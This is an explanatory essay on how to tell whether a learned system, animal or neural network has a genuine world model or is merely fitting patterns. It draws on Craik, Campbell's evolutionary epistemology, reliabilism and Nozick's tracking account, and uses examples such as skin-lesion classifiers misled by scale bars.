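# Telling world models from pattern-fitting in learned systems

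## What it means to have a model of the world

A world model is a structure inside a system that represents the system's environment. The idea comes from psychology, and researchers in artificial intelligence now use the term to distinguish two ways of predicting well. A system may predict well because something inside it matches how its environment works. It may instead be pattern-fitting, which means it has stored regularities from past data that happen to hold wherever anyone has tested it, without any structure that matches what produced them. The difference matters for any learned system, meaning anything whose behaviour has been shaped by selection or feedback, such as an animal, a person, a scientific community or a neural network.

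Two tic-tac-toe programs could always choose the same moves but work differently. One uses a table in which its programmer has listed every possible sequence of moves, about 550,000 counting unfinished games, with a good reply beside each sequence that calls for one. The program looks up the moves so far and plays the reply. The other program keeps a grid of nine cells, writes each new mark into it, and searches ahead from the grid for a move that does not lose. No number of ordinary games would tell the two apart. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use a similar table, which predicts board positions instead of choosing moves, to argue that perfect performance does not prove that a system has a model. They write that it seems unhelpful to say that a program reading from such a table has a model of the game.

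Two tests could show the difference. The first is to start a game with two crosses already on the board. The grid program can still play, because it can search from any arrangement of marks, but the table has no entry for such a game. The second is to change something inside each program. The half-million sequences lead to only 5,478 different boards, so the table covers the same board many times in separate entries. Changing one entry affects play only after that exact sequence, even if a different order of moves leads to the same board. In the grid program, a change to how it treats a board affects play however the game reached that board. Deliberately changing one thing to see what follows from it is called an intervention.

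This is easy to determine for the two tic-tac-toe programs because somebody wrote them and can say how they work. A neural network learns its method in training, so there is no programmer who wrote the method and can explain it.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large language model. A photograph or a piece of text goes in as a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives into a new list and passes it to the next layer, and the last list is the output. The lists in between are the network's activations. The adjustable numbers start out random, so the output is worthless at first. Training compares the output with the right answer, shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over millions of examples.

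A language model is trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text that somebody wrote. If the network gave the correct word probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*. This is about 0.05 for a word rated at 95 per cent and 4.6 for a word rated at 1 per cent. Training lowers the average penalty, which depends only on *p* and not on how the network arrived at it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, remarks that this objective does not explicitly aim at learning how environments change, but that text is full of events, actions and consequences, so a network may learn something about them anyway.

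The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases from which a system learned. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalize from limited data in one way rather than another. Every learner needs such a tendency because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of data, a fact behind the philosopher Nelson Goodman's well-known riddle of induction. For example, a network trained on a tenth of all tic-tac-toe games might then treat any two sequences of moves that reach the same board alike, or it might rely on the last two moves. Both habits could fit the training games, but only the first amounts to keeping track of the game.

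### Craik's small-scale model

The idea that minds work by modelling is older than today's learned systems. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik considered how an engineer can find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building it. The engineer translates the physical process into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into a claim about the bridge. Machines already did something similar, and Craik supposed that nervous systems do too. In his account, an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise.

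Craik defines a model as a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. The model has to work in the same way as the process in the respects that matter at the moment, though the two need not look alike. By this standard, the tic-tac-toe table is a poor candidate for a model, because nothing in the arrangement of its entries corresponds to the way marks share a row.

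Kelvin's tide predictor, Craik's favourite example of a model, captures only part of what makes the tide and fits the rest to data. The machine uses pulleys and levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies, which reproduces the rise and fall of the water at a given port. The frequencies come from the motions of the sun and moon, but the size and timing of each oscillation come from past records of that port. If engineers dredge the harbour, the machine will keep predicting the old tides until someone resets it using new measurements.

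Experiments on animals soon gave the idea some support. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Edward Tolman's 1948 report that rats which had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, routes that a list of rewarded turns would not contain. By the late 1980s, however, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on explicit internal models. He held that "the world is its own best model", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. A robot that can look again does have less need to remember, but looking again cannot show what would happen if the robot did something it has not done yet. Craik wanted a model for predicting such outcomes.

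### Three senses of the term

People who ask whether a network has a world model are often asking different questions. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, object that the same term covers predictors, representations and causal models, which commit their builders to quite different things. Their example of a robot at a table with a red block, a blue block and a goal region helps distinguish these meanings.

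In the weakest sense, the robot has a world model if something inside it represents the state. The state is the set of facts about the environment at a given moment that determine what can happen next, such as where the blocks are and whether one leans on the other. Li and colleagues use the term only in this sense and leave the effects of actions to future work. Their formal definition requires, roughly, a simple function that computes the state from the network's activations. But a representation is an internal state that the system uses as standing for something, and Wu (2026) points out in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that a researcher may recover a location from a network's activations without having shown that the network uses it.

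A stronger sense requires the robot to predict the results of its actions, such as where the red block will end up if the gripper pushes it left. This is what "world model" usually means in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) uses the term for an approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. The survey *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) attributes a similar emphasis on actions to Danijar Hafner, whose systems predict compressed internal codes instead of raw images.

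Zhu distinguishes action-conditioned prediction from passive prediction, which is easy to confuse with it. An action-conditioned model estimates *p*(next observation | history, action). A network that learns from video alone estimates *p*(next observation | past observations), so it averages over whatever the people in the recordings did. After enough traffic footage, it will predict that cars slow down at a crossing, but it can't predict what happens if the driver keeps a foot on the accelerator.

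In the strongest sense, a model of the world captures the mechanism that produces the data. A network can predict the outcomes of actions in its data without capturing that mechanism. Suppose the robot's data come from human operators who knew that some blocks were too heavy to move and never pushed those. Every pushed block in the recordings slides, so a network can learn that pushing makes blocks slide, be right about every recording, and fail the first time the robot pushes a heavy one. Kori and Russo explain that a prediction given an action matches the effect of taking that action only if no unmeasured factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. Here, the block's weight influences both. They therefore want a model to contain the right variables and the causal relations among them. Vafa and colleagues (2025) also look for mechanism in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*,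 where they ask whether a network's inductive bias is towards Newtonian mechanics. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) uses the same sense when she describes world models as compressed, simulatable and causal.

Mitchell also describes Jacob Andreas's scale, which sorts models by the questions they can be used to answer. A lookup table works only for the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the sun, and an orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, shows their relative positions tomorrow. Predicting how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity.

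Zhu's own definition is broad enough to include nearly everyone's work. It covers any learned representation of an environment's "structure, state, or dynamics" that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making, so a system qualifies by representing just one of the first three for just one of those uses. That breadth is reasonable in an introduction to a whole field, but it settles few arguments, because a system can meet one criterion and fail another. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), warns that a video generator may produce strikingly realistic futures and still lose hidden state or causal structure.

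Some well-known disagreements seem smaller once the definitions are compared. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that a network trained to predict text learns a world model, which he describes as a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world. Yann LeCun, who denies that such networks have world models, uses the term for a system that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Evidence that a language model represents some state of affairs would at least partly support Sutskever's claim but do little to weaken LeCun's denial.

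### Rulers in photographs of skin

In the standard cautionary tale about pattern-fitting, researchers trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training data, but the researchers noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. In their data, photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. So, in the researchers' words, quoted by Mitchell, the algorithm "inadvertently 'learned' that rulers are malignant". The link between rulers and cancer is a spurious regularity, a correlation that holds in the training data but fails when conditions change.

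The remark about rulers was an observation, but an experiment on a different network, already on the market, tested the effect of such markings directly. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally laid six different scale bars over images of 130 moles, 107 of them benign and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the network correctly classified 87.9 per cent of the benign moles. With four of the bars, that figure fell to between 43.9 per cent and zero, and at zero the network classified every benign mole as cancer. It detected about as many melanomas as before. Since the moles were the same throughout, the bars must have caused the change. The other two bars had no clear effect on the figure, which suggests that the network was responding to some visual detail of particular bars and had no general concept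 of a ruler.

Earlier neural networks used many heuristics, which are rules that give the right answer only on a limited range of inputs. Mitchell describes a language model that seemed able to judge whether one sentence implies another but was relying on how many words the two shared. Another network played the video game Breakout well but stopped doing so when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels.

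### What accuracy leaves open

Researchers usually test a network on data held back from training. But those data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they contain the same spurious regularities. A network that relies on rulers to identify cancer will score well on new photographs from the same clinics, because rulers accompany cancer in those photographs too. More test cases of the same kind would not expose the problem. The tic-tac-toe table is the extreme case, since it is correct in every legal game.

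A network can predict perfectly without having a model of the world. Zhu gives the example of networks that learn to predict their own next internal code instead of the next image. A network that assigns the same code to every image will predict the next code without error, but the code contains no information. A poor score is also weak evidence that a system lacks a model. The grid program would lose games if its search were careless, even though its record of the board would still be right.

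Testing a system under changed conditions gives better evidence of whether it has a world model. Wu describes a system that stores a map of six locations, recording which of the fifteen possible passages between them exist, and computes routes from that map. A system that only stores the best route for each of the fifteen pairs of locations would give the same answers as long as the network stayed the same. But if each passage can be open or closed, there are 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, possible networks. To cover them all, the list of routes would need nearly half a million entries, while the map needs only one update for each passage that changes. If a system keeps giving correct routes as passages open and close, it probably has something like the map.

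A system that handles unfamiliar cases probably has a model of the world, but this isn't certain. A large network can store a very long list of answers, and when a language model has learned from much of the internet, researchers often cannot tell which of their test cases are unfamiliar to it. Success also wouldn't show that the system can build new models. As Wu argues, a system may reason flawlessly with a map it has but be unable to build a map of another place from reports about it.

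A system may fit a definition of a world model only in part. Craik held that any model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. Li and colleagues add that trained networks seldom match a definition exactly, and that a network may combine a world model with assorted heuristics. Their example is a small network that they and others had earlier trained on moves in the board game Othello. They had found a representation of the board inside it, and later investigators found that it also used brittle rules to predict moves. Li and colleagues say that in such a case the world model explains only part of the behaviour. Programs that people write can be mixed in the same way. Many chess programs play the opening from a stored book of moves and start calculating only when the book runs out.

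## Knowledge as a product of variation and selection

Evolutionary epistemology uses variation and selection to explain how structures inside animals come to fit the world outside, even though animals have no programmer. It extends this explanation from bodies to senses, habits, beliefs and scientific theories. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who named the field in 1974, had set out its central mechanism in 1960. He revised it in his last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity*, which the journal *Evolution and Cognition* published in 1997, after his death. If Campbell is right, world models and lucky habits arise in the same way, so we cannot tell from a structure's origin which of the two it is.

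### An organism in warm water

*Learning and Model-Building* (Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001) gives a simple example of this mechanism, a small aquatic organism that has to stay in water of the right temperature. It can sense three conditions (too hot, too cold, just right) and do three things (go up, go down, do nothing). Its genes fix one action for each condition, which allows 3³ = 27 sets of rules. Warmer water lies above, so the organism must go down when it is too hot and up when it is too cold. Any action will do when the temperature is right, so three of the 27 sets keep the organism alive, and the other 24 eventually kill it. Mutation produces different sets, and organisms with fatal ones die. Of the three remaining sets, the one that does nothing at the right temperature takes over because it uses the least energy.

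The surviving rules reflect the fact that the water gets warmer towards the surface, but not the reason it does. Fresh water is densest at about 4 °C, so the warmest water in an ice-covered lake lies at the bottom. In such a lake, the same rules would send a cold organism up towards the ice.

Campbell held that every process of this kind needs a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting, and a means of keeping and copying what is selected. He called the variation "blind", meaning that it occurs without foresight of which variations will succeed, though some may be more likely to occur than others. He argued that if an organism could foresee that a change would work, it would be using knowledge it already had, so new knowledge has to come from trials whose results were not yet known.

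### Tests that stand in for the environment

When death is the only test of an organism's rules, finding a bad rule kills the organism, and the death shows only that something in the whole set of rules was bad. Ten conditions, each paired with one of ten actions, already give ten billion possible sets to search. Campbell's solution is the vicarious selector, an internal test that stands in for the environment.

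Suppose a descendant of the aquatic organism feels discomfort when it is too hot or too cold, and can change its rules during its lifetime. If it tries going up when it is too hot and feels worse, it drops that rule. Discomfort now eliminates bad rules, as death did among its ancestors. Selection by death also shaped the discomfort itself, since relatives that felt comfortable at lethal temperatures left no offspring.

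Campbell's 1960 scheme generalises this in three claims. The first is that blind variation and selective retention lie behind every real increase in knowledge. The second is that the shortcuts that replace slower trials are themselves products of earlier variation and selection, and the third is that each shortcut also works by variation and selection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* lists the ten levels he had distinguished by 1974. They begin with bacteria that search for food without memory. Next come substitutes for movement, such as a bat's echolocation or a blind person's cane, followed by habit, instinct and thought supported by sight. The sixth level is thought supported by memory, which lets someone who remembers the shape of a staircase try out ways of getting a piano up it without lifting the piano. The last four are imitation, language, cultural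 transmission and science.

The higher levels are faster but not always more accurate, and a stand-in can fail to match what it stands for. Sweetness, for example, stands in for energy in food, but saccharin tastes sweet and provides none.

By 1995 Campbell wanted to reserve the word "knowledge" for vicarious processes. He had earlier applied it to any stored program that adapts an organism to its surroundings, but had come to think that this put a needless obstacle between him and other philosophers. Under the revised definition, the organism with fixed rules has no knowledge, but its descendant does. The philosopher Peter Munz instead treated every organism as a theory about its environment, so that a fish represents water by its structure and functioning. Campbell's narrower usage is more helpful for telling models from mere fit, because a fish's fin suits water but the fish does not use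 it to stand for water.

### Inherited hypotheses and disposable theories

Immanuel Kant argued that people do not learn space, time and causality from experience, because the mind needs them to have any experience at all. In *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz accepted that they come before an individual's experience but argued that they evolved. He wrote that they fit the world for the same reason that a horse's hoof fits the steppe before the horse is born. He called them "inherited working hypotheses". Like any hypothesis, they can fail, and he thought physicists had already found that they fail inside the atom.

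Lorenz's best evidence on how such equipment differs between species concerns the water shrew, which learns its paths by rote. If a path loops back so that two stretches almost touch, the shrew still runs the whole loop, whereas rats soon find the short cut, as they did in Tolman's maze. If someone removes an object the shrew has learned to jump over, it becomes disoriented, runs back to a familiar point and tries again, like a child interrupted while reciting a poem. The shrew has stored the places in the correct order but almost nothing else about how they are laid out, and Lorenz does not conclude that it is wrong about space.

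Lorenz also describes a greylag goose that had learned to reach his room by a detour to a window. One evening, in a hurry, it took the direct route up the stairs for the first time, stopped on the third step, went back down, made the detour and then climbed calmly. He thought the goose could see the short route but habit kept the bird from using it. A single anecdote cannot establish this, but it suggests why behaviour that looks rote may hide a better model.

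An animal with a bad inherited hypothesis may die of it. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that people can put their hypotheses into words and reject the bad ones instead of dying from them. On his account, a scientist makes a bold conjecture, works out what should happen if it is true, and gives it up if a test shows otherwise. A thought experiment in Popper's *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968) supports the idea that theories can exist independently of the people who hold them. He imagined that all machines had vanished, along with everyone's knowledge of how to use them. If the libraries survived, people could recover after much suffering. If the libraries vanished too, the ability to learn from books would be useless.

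### Why theories are not like eyes

Lorenz was explaining cognitive organs, while Popper was explaining theories. The philosopher Michael Bradie separated these two projects in 1986, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* stresses that either could succeed even if the other failed. Natural selection could have produced the brain even if science does not work by selection, and science could work by selection even if the brain's talent for it were a by-product of something else.

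Campbell came to think that comparing science to evolution does nothing to justify scientific beliefs. Natural selection plausibly would not have left people with eyes that regularly mislead them, but nobody would argue that it could not have left them with untrustworthy colleagues. Variation, selection and branching descent also describe the Appalachian churches his relatives attended as well as they describe physics. Languages evolve too, but Portuguese is in no way adapted to Portugal, and Campbell remarks that Romanian would serve just as well there with a dozen or so loan-words for gathering cork.

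For Campbell, selection supports a belief to the extent that the world itself plausibly helped select it over its rivals. Other factors always influence the selection too. How a mosaic of a street looks depends on both the street and the size and colour of the available stones. Similarly, a scientific field has to recruit students, fill journals and keep its members loyal, and these needs affect which beliefs survive in it.

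Experiments give the world more influence on which beliefs are kept. Campbell compares them with a ritual in which hunters roast a caribou's shoulder blade and use the cracks to choose where to hunt. Both are designed to keep human hunches out of the answer. But that is not enough, because the cracks do not depend on where the caribou are, while the reading on a well-designed instrument does depend on what it measures.

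### Thirteen ways for a belief to survive

Campbell sorted selectors by what does the selecting, whereas *Objective, Subjective and Intersubjective Selectors of Knowledge* (Heylighen, 1997) sorts them by the qualities they favour and arrives at thirteen criteria.

| Class | Criterion | When a belief does well |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Invariance | Its object still appears when the sense, time or observer changes |
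| Objective | Distinctiveness | Different objects produce different, detailed perceptions |
| Objective | Controllability | Its object reacts differently to different actions |
| Subjective | Individual utility | It helps the holder reach a goal |
| Subjective | Simplicity | It has few parts, given the concepts the holder already has |
| Subjective | Coherence | It connects with the holder's other beliefs and does not contradict them |
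| Subjective | Novelty | It is unexpected enough to attract attention |
| Intersubjective | Publicity | Its holders work to spread it |
| Intersubjective | Expressivity | The available language or medium expresses it easily |
| Intersubjective | Formality | Its wording means the same in every context |
| Intersubjective | Collective utility | It benefits a group, even if it is useless to one person alone |
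| Intersubjective | Conformity | Most people already hold it |
| Intersubjective | Authority | A recognised expert backs it |

Heylighen treats a belief's chance of survival as a kind of weighted sum of its scores on various criteria, so a belief can fail every objective criterion and still spread. Campbell's account of early city-states is an example. In Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, Peru and elsewhere, rulers and priests preached similar duties, such as honesty within the group and courage in its defence, and promised rewards and punishments after death. Campbell suggests that groups with such beliefs cooperated better and that other groups copied them, though he calls selection between groups problematic and parts of his theory vulnerable.

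These beliefs did well on Heylighen's criteria of collective utility, conformity and authority, but badly on invariance, because the gods and the geography of the afterlife differed widely from city to city. If the beliefs had reflected something real, the details should have agreed better. They also failed on controllability, since nobody could act on the afterlife and observe the result. Heylighen's opposite example is a relativistic quantum model of the beryllium atom, which may meet every objective criterion even though hardly anyone will learn it or pass it on.

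In Heylighen's view, science differs from other traditions by building the objective criteria into its method, which then works as a vicarious selector. This difference is one of degree. Of his three objective criteria, controllability comes closest to separating a model from a spurious regularity. Rulers appeared with melanomas in photographs from many patients, so the link had some invariance, but it gave no control over the mole, because drawing a ruler on a photograph does not change the mole itself.

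The scheme is less exact than the table suggests. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Knowledge Selection Criteria* argues that some models are better than others but there is generally no best one, since each may do better on a different criterion. A sum with fixed weights would rank any two beliefs or score them as equal. The weights must therefore change with the context, and Heylighen offers no way to measure them.

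### Objections to the account

Scientists' guesses seem informed rather than blind. A plumber looking for a leak starts with the joints, and a chemist looking for a catalyst starts with metals that have worked before. *The Principle of Blind Variation* replies that such expectations themselves came from earlier trial and error, and postulates that this is true of all informed guesses. On this account, the blind variation happened somewhere in the history of a guess, but that explains little about how a good chemist guesses today.

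It also invites the charge that the theory is true by definition. In *Without Miracles* (1995), Gary Cziko concedes that one can state selection theory as a tautology, but he denies that this makes it false and thinks it also has falsifiable versions. Campbell's version depends heavily on what counts as a gain in knowledge. He excludes whatever one could deduce from existing knowledge, yet a mathematician who proves a theorem has surely learned something. Campbell could answer that finding a proof takes many false starts. This is often true, but it is a claim about how mathematicians work and does not follow from the definition.

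Selection can explain why a rule has worked so far, but it does not guarantee that the rule will keep working. Campbell agreed, and said he had always sided with the sceptics on this question. His example is a fruit tree in New England that blossoms in response to temperature and, through later refinements, to daylight. The tree's rules summarise thousands of past springs, yet a late frost can still destroy the whole crop. Reacting strongly to each bad year would make matters worse, because the species would then be adapting to accidents.

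Survival is also a coarse filter, because it depends on how much harm errors do, not on how many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a "sea moss" that can detect predatory slugs by a chemical in the water and grow spines, at some loss of fitness. Suppose that slugs come one time in ten, that growing spines needlessly lowers fitness by 1 unit, and that meeting a slug without spines lowers it by 100. Over ten occasions, a moss that always grows spines loses 9 units. A moss whose detector is right 90 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.9 units to false alarms and 10 to missed slugs, or 10.9 in total. The moss that always grows spines therefore does better, even if maintaining a detector doesn't lower fitness.

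Lorenz replies to such worries that a coarse picture can still be a picture. He compares inherited categories to the dots of a newspaper photograph, which break up under a magnifying glass but correspond to something in the scene. Campbell adds that learning and vision select more finely than death does and respond to the present surroundings. Both replies apply to an organism that has some kind of detector, but the moss that always grows spines has no picture at all of where the slugs are.

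### Natural selection and gradient descent

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which reduces training error through repeated small corrections. People often compare this to evolution, and the comparison is partly accurate. In the standard model of selection, a type with a share *p* of one generation has a share *p*′ = *pw*/*w̄* of the next, where *w* is its fitness and *w̄* is the population's average fitness. A type with 20 per cent of the population and a fitness 10 per cent above average grows to 22 per cent. In gradient descent, a network's adjustable numbers θ become θ′ = θ − η∇*L*(θ), where *L* is the penalty for errors, ∇*L* lists the rates at which *L* changes with each number, and η sets the size of the step.

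Selection, like training, acts only on results, so a lookup table and a world model with equal fitness would spread equally fast. Selection can even follow a gradient. The geneticist Russell Lande showed in the 1970s that when a population varies slightly in heritable traits, the average values of those traits move roughly in the direction that raises fitness, as far as the available variation allows.

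The two processes find that direction differently. Selection has to produce variants and let some fail. If someone drew rule sets for the aquatic organism at random, it would take nine draws on average to hit one of the three that work, and a failure wouldn't show which rule was at fault. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each number would affect the penalty before it changes anything. If a network went up when it was too hot, that specific response would be corrected. Campbell insisted that organisms receive no such instruction from the environment. A network's starting numbers and the order of its examples are still random, but the corrections are not blind.

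A follower of Campbell could reply that the penalty is a vicarious selector, a stand-in for what engineers want that they found by trial and error. This seems right, and it explains why a network can learn about rulers when its makers wanted it to learn about cancer. But it places the blind variation in the history of engineering rather than in the network's training. Genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidate solutions at random, are much closer to evolution. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because the system tries actions and is rewarded for some of them, but often uses a gradient to adjust itself afterwards.

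Another difference is that engineers usually fix the penalty before training, whereas organisms change the conditions that select them, as beavers do when they build dams. Natural selection also penalizes wasted energy. In the aquatic example, competition removed the rules that wasted energy, even though they kept the organism alive. Ordinary training removes unneeded mechanisms only if the penalty or the training procedure happens to discourage them, so a trained network may keep a heuristic it no longer needs alongside a model that does the same job.

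## When an internal state tracks something outside

Selection and training both keep whatever works, so an inner state's success does not show whether it represents anything. Many philosophers have looked instead at the relation between the state and the thing it might represent. The simplest such relation is correlation, so perhaps a state represents a thing, or amounts to knowledge of it, whenever the two vary together.

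### Why correlation is too cheap

The standard measure of how far two things vary together is mutual information. It builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty: *H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*). If *X* has eight equally likely values, its entropy is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the value. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*),

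where *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *Y*.

In the essay series *The accumulation of knowledge*, Alex Flint (2021) asks what it means physically for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. In one example, a computer with a camera inside a shipping container looks for an object and records its location. Suppose the object is equally likely to be in any of eight places. If the computer always records the right one, its memory has 3 bits of mutual information with the object's location. If the camera is so blurred that it shows only which half of the container the object is in, the mutual information is 1 bit. An observer could measure this by repeating the search many times with the object in different places, without knowing how the computer encodes locations.

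But the light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's case, where it disturbs atoms in ways that depend on where the object is. The case may therefore end up with as much mutual information with the object's position as the memory has. Heat and stray light disturb the same atoms and may obscure most of the object's traces in the case. Photographic film, however, could record the whole scene in detail, and nobody would say that it knew where the object was.

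Flint's other counterexample is a computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws the circuit diagram. The computer is surely learning about itself. Yet the mutual information between any object and itself equals its entropy, *I*(*X*;*X*) = *H*(*X*), whether or not the object has examined anything, so by this measure even a rock has perfect self-knowledge. Flint concludes that knowledge requires information that is useful and accessible.

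*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) divides that requirement further into three parts: the information is useful for the system's goals, it is in a format that the rest of the system can use, and the system actually uses it. Information can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Signals leaving the retina contain useful information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process them a lot before that information is in a usable format. Conversely, a rat's brain might clearly record the texture of a maze's walls in a usable format, even though that information doesn't help the rat find food.

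Mutual information also cannot be false in the way a representation can. If the computer in the container consistently swapped left and right in its records, it would still have 3 bits of mutual information, but a robot relying on those records would reach the wrong way. Baker and colleagues make the same point with prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer at first reaches left for things on the right, yet their visual system carries as much information as anyone else's. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a rock with a thermometer. Both convey information, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature.

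### Reliability and tracking

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, faced a similar difficulty with luck. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be both true and justified and still fall short of knowledge, because it is true by accident. One response, reliabilism, looks at how the believer came to hold the belief. Its best-known version comes from Alvin Goldman, who proposed it in 1979 as a theory of justification and later extended it to knowledge. For a type of process *M*, let

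*r*(*M*) = (true beliefs that *M* produces) / (all beliefs that *M* produces).

A belief is justified if *r*(*M*) is high enough. The threshold is vague, but it is well above one half and need not be 1, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). Perception and memory are reliable enough to meet it, but wishful thinking is not. Beliefs reached by inference also need justified premises. The simplest extension of this account counts any true belief produced by a reliable process as knowledge. The philosopher Fred Dretske liked accounts of this kind because they imply that frogs and dogs can know things without having to justify them.

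Robert Nozick asked instead what the believer would have thought if the facts had been different. His account appeared in 1981, and *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988) is a shortened version. A person *S* knows that *p* if four conditions hold:

1. *p* is true.
2. *S* believes that *p*.
3. not-*p* → not-(*S* believes that *p*): if *p* were false, *S* would not believe it.
4. *p* → *S* believes that *p*: if *p* were true, *S* would believe it.

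The arrow roughly concerns the possible situations most like the actual one, rather than logical implication. Condition 3 is therefore about what *S* would believe if *p* were false and as little else as possible were different. Condition 4 adds to the first two because it also covers slightly different situations in which *p* is still true. If all four conditions hold, the belief "tracks" the truth.

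Suppose Henry is driving through ordinary countryside, sees a barn in a field and believes there is a barn there. He would not have believed this if the field had been empty, and he still would have if the barn had stood a little further back, so he passes. Now suppose the district is full of papier-mâché barns that look real from the road, and Henry happens to be looking at a real one. If it had not been there, a fake might well have stood in its place, and he would still have believed there was a barn. He therefore fails condition 3, although his eyes and the barn are the same as before.

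We can apply the test to networks too, if we treat a network's classification as a belief. The network that Winkler and colleagues misled with scale bars correctly classifies a melanoma as cancer when it appears beside the most misleading of those bars, but it would have classified a benign mole the same way. It therefore fails condition 3, and a score that counted only detected melanomas would not reveal this.

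Condition 4 excludes a case in which scientists keep someone in a tank and stimulate the person's brain to produce the belief "I am in a tank". The belief is true, and the person would not hold it outside the tank. But the scientists could as easily have produced the opposite belief, so the person's belief does not track the truth. Nozick also had to hold the method of forming the belief fixed. A grandmother who sees that her grandson is well knows that he is, even if her family would have told her he was well had he been ill.

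The best-known counterexample to condition 3 is Saul Kripke's. Suppose all the fake barns are green and all the real ones are red, though Henry doesn't know this. He looks at a real one. If no red barn had been there, he would not have believed he saw one, so that belief passes. But he might have seen a green fake and believed it was a barn, so his belief that he sees a barn fails. Under Nozick's conditions, then, Henry knows that there is a red barn in front of him but not that there is a barn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists now reject condition 3. Many prefer a safety condition, which requires that *p* be true in all nearby situations in which *S* believes it. Applying that condition requires deciding which situations count as nearby.

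Laurence BonJour's counterexample to reliabilism is a clairvoyant named Norman. His power is perfectly reliable, but he has no reason to think he has it. He finds himself believing that the President is in New York. A reliable process produced this belief, yet most people hesitate to call it justified. The case may be a bigger problem for a theory of human justification than for a theory of what a frog or a network knows, since frogs and networks don't usually have opinions about their own reliability.

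### Which process counts

A different objection matters more for networks. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The events in Smith's brain happen only once, so they have a success rate only as instances of a type. They belong to many types, including seeing, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last usually fails, but Smith can see through this obstruction because it is a window. Each type has a different *r*(*M*), so the theory implies nothing about Smith's belief until someone specifies which type counts.

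Conee and Feldman require a general rule for choosing the type of process whose reliability decides whether a belief is justified. The rule must agree with sensible judgements about which beliefs are justified, and it must not bring in the quality of the evidence under another name. They doubt that anyone can supply one. A type that is too broad groups careful judgements with careless ones. If the type is so narrow that it contains only one belief, its reliability is 1 or 0, depending on whether that belief is true.

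Without a scale bar in the mole images, the network raised about 13 false alarms. There were only 23 melanomas, so at most 23 of its 36 cancer verdicts, or 64 per cent, could have been right. With the worst scale bar, the same network raised 107 false alarms, and at most 18 per cent of its cancer verdicts could have been right. To judge whether its verdict on a particular image came from a reliable process, we have to decide whether the process is "classifying moles" or "classifying moles beside that bar".

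The philosopher Jack Lyons proposed in 2019 that the relevant type is the algorithm the mind is running, together with the psychological factors that affect how it runs, such as lighting and attention. This answer is promising for a network because researchers can examine its computation directly. But they would have to find out how the network works before they could assess its reliability, and the reliability score was supposed to help them find that out.

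### What a state is supposed to indicate

Goldman and Nozick both start with a belief whose content is already known, such as the belief that there is a barn. With an animal's nerve cells or a network's activations, the content is in question. The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained why correlation cannot determine that content. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in poor light", so it is correct even when a horse causes it. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply it to machine learning, where researchers often call any internal encoding a representation. They argue that correlations between activations and inputs cannot settle what the activations represent.

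Dretske's first solution was a learning period. While someone is learning what dogs are, only dogs trigger the state, and this fixes its content. Afterwards a horse can trigger it by mistake. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) finds a gap in this step of the account. One difficulty is that a horse in poor light would have triggered the state during the learning period too, so even during that period the state would have indicated only "dog or horse in poor light".

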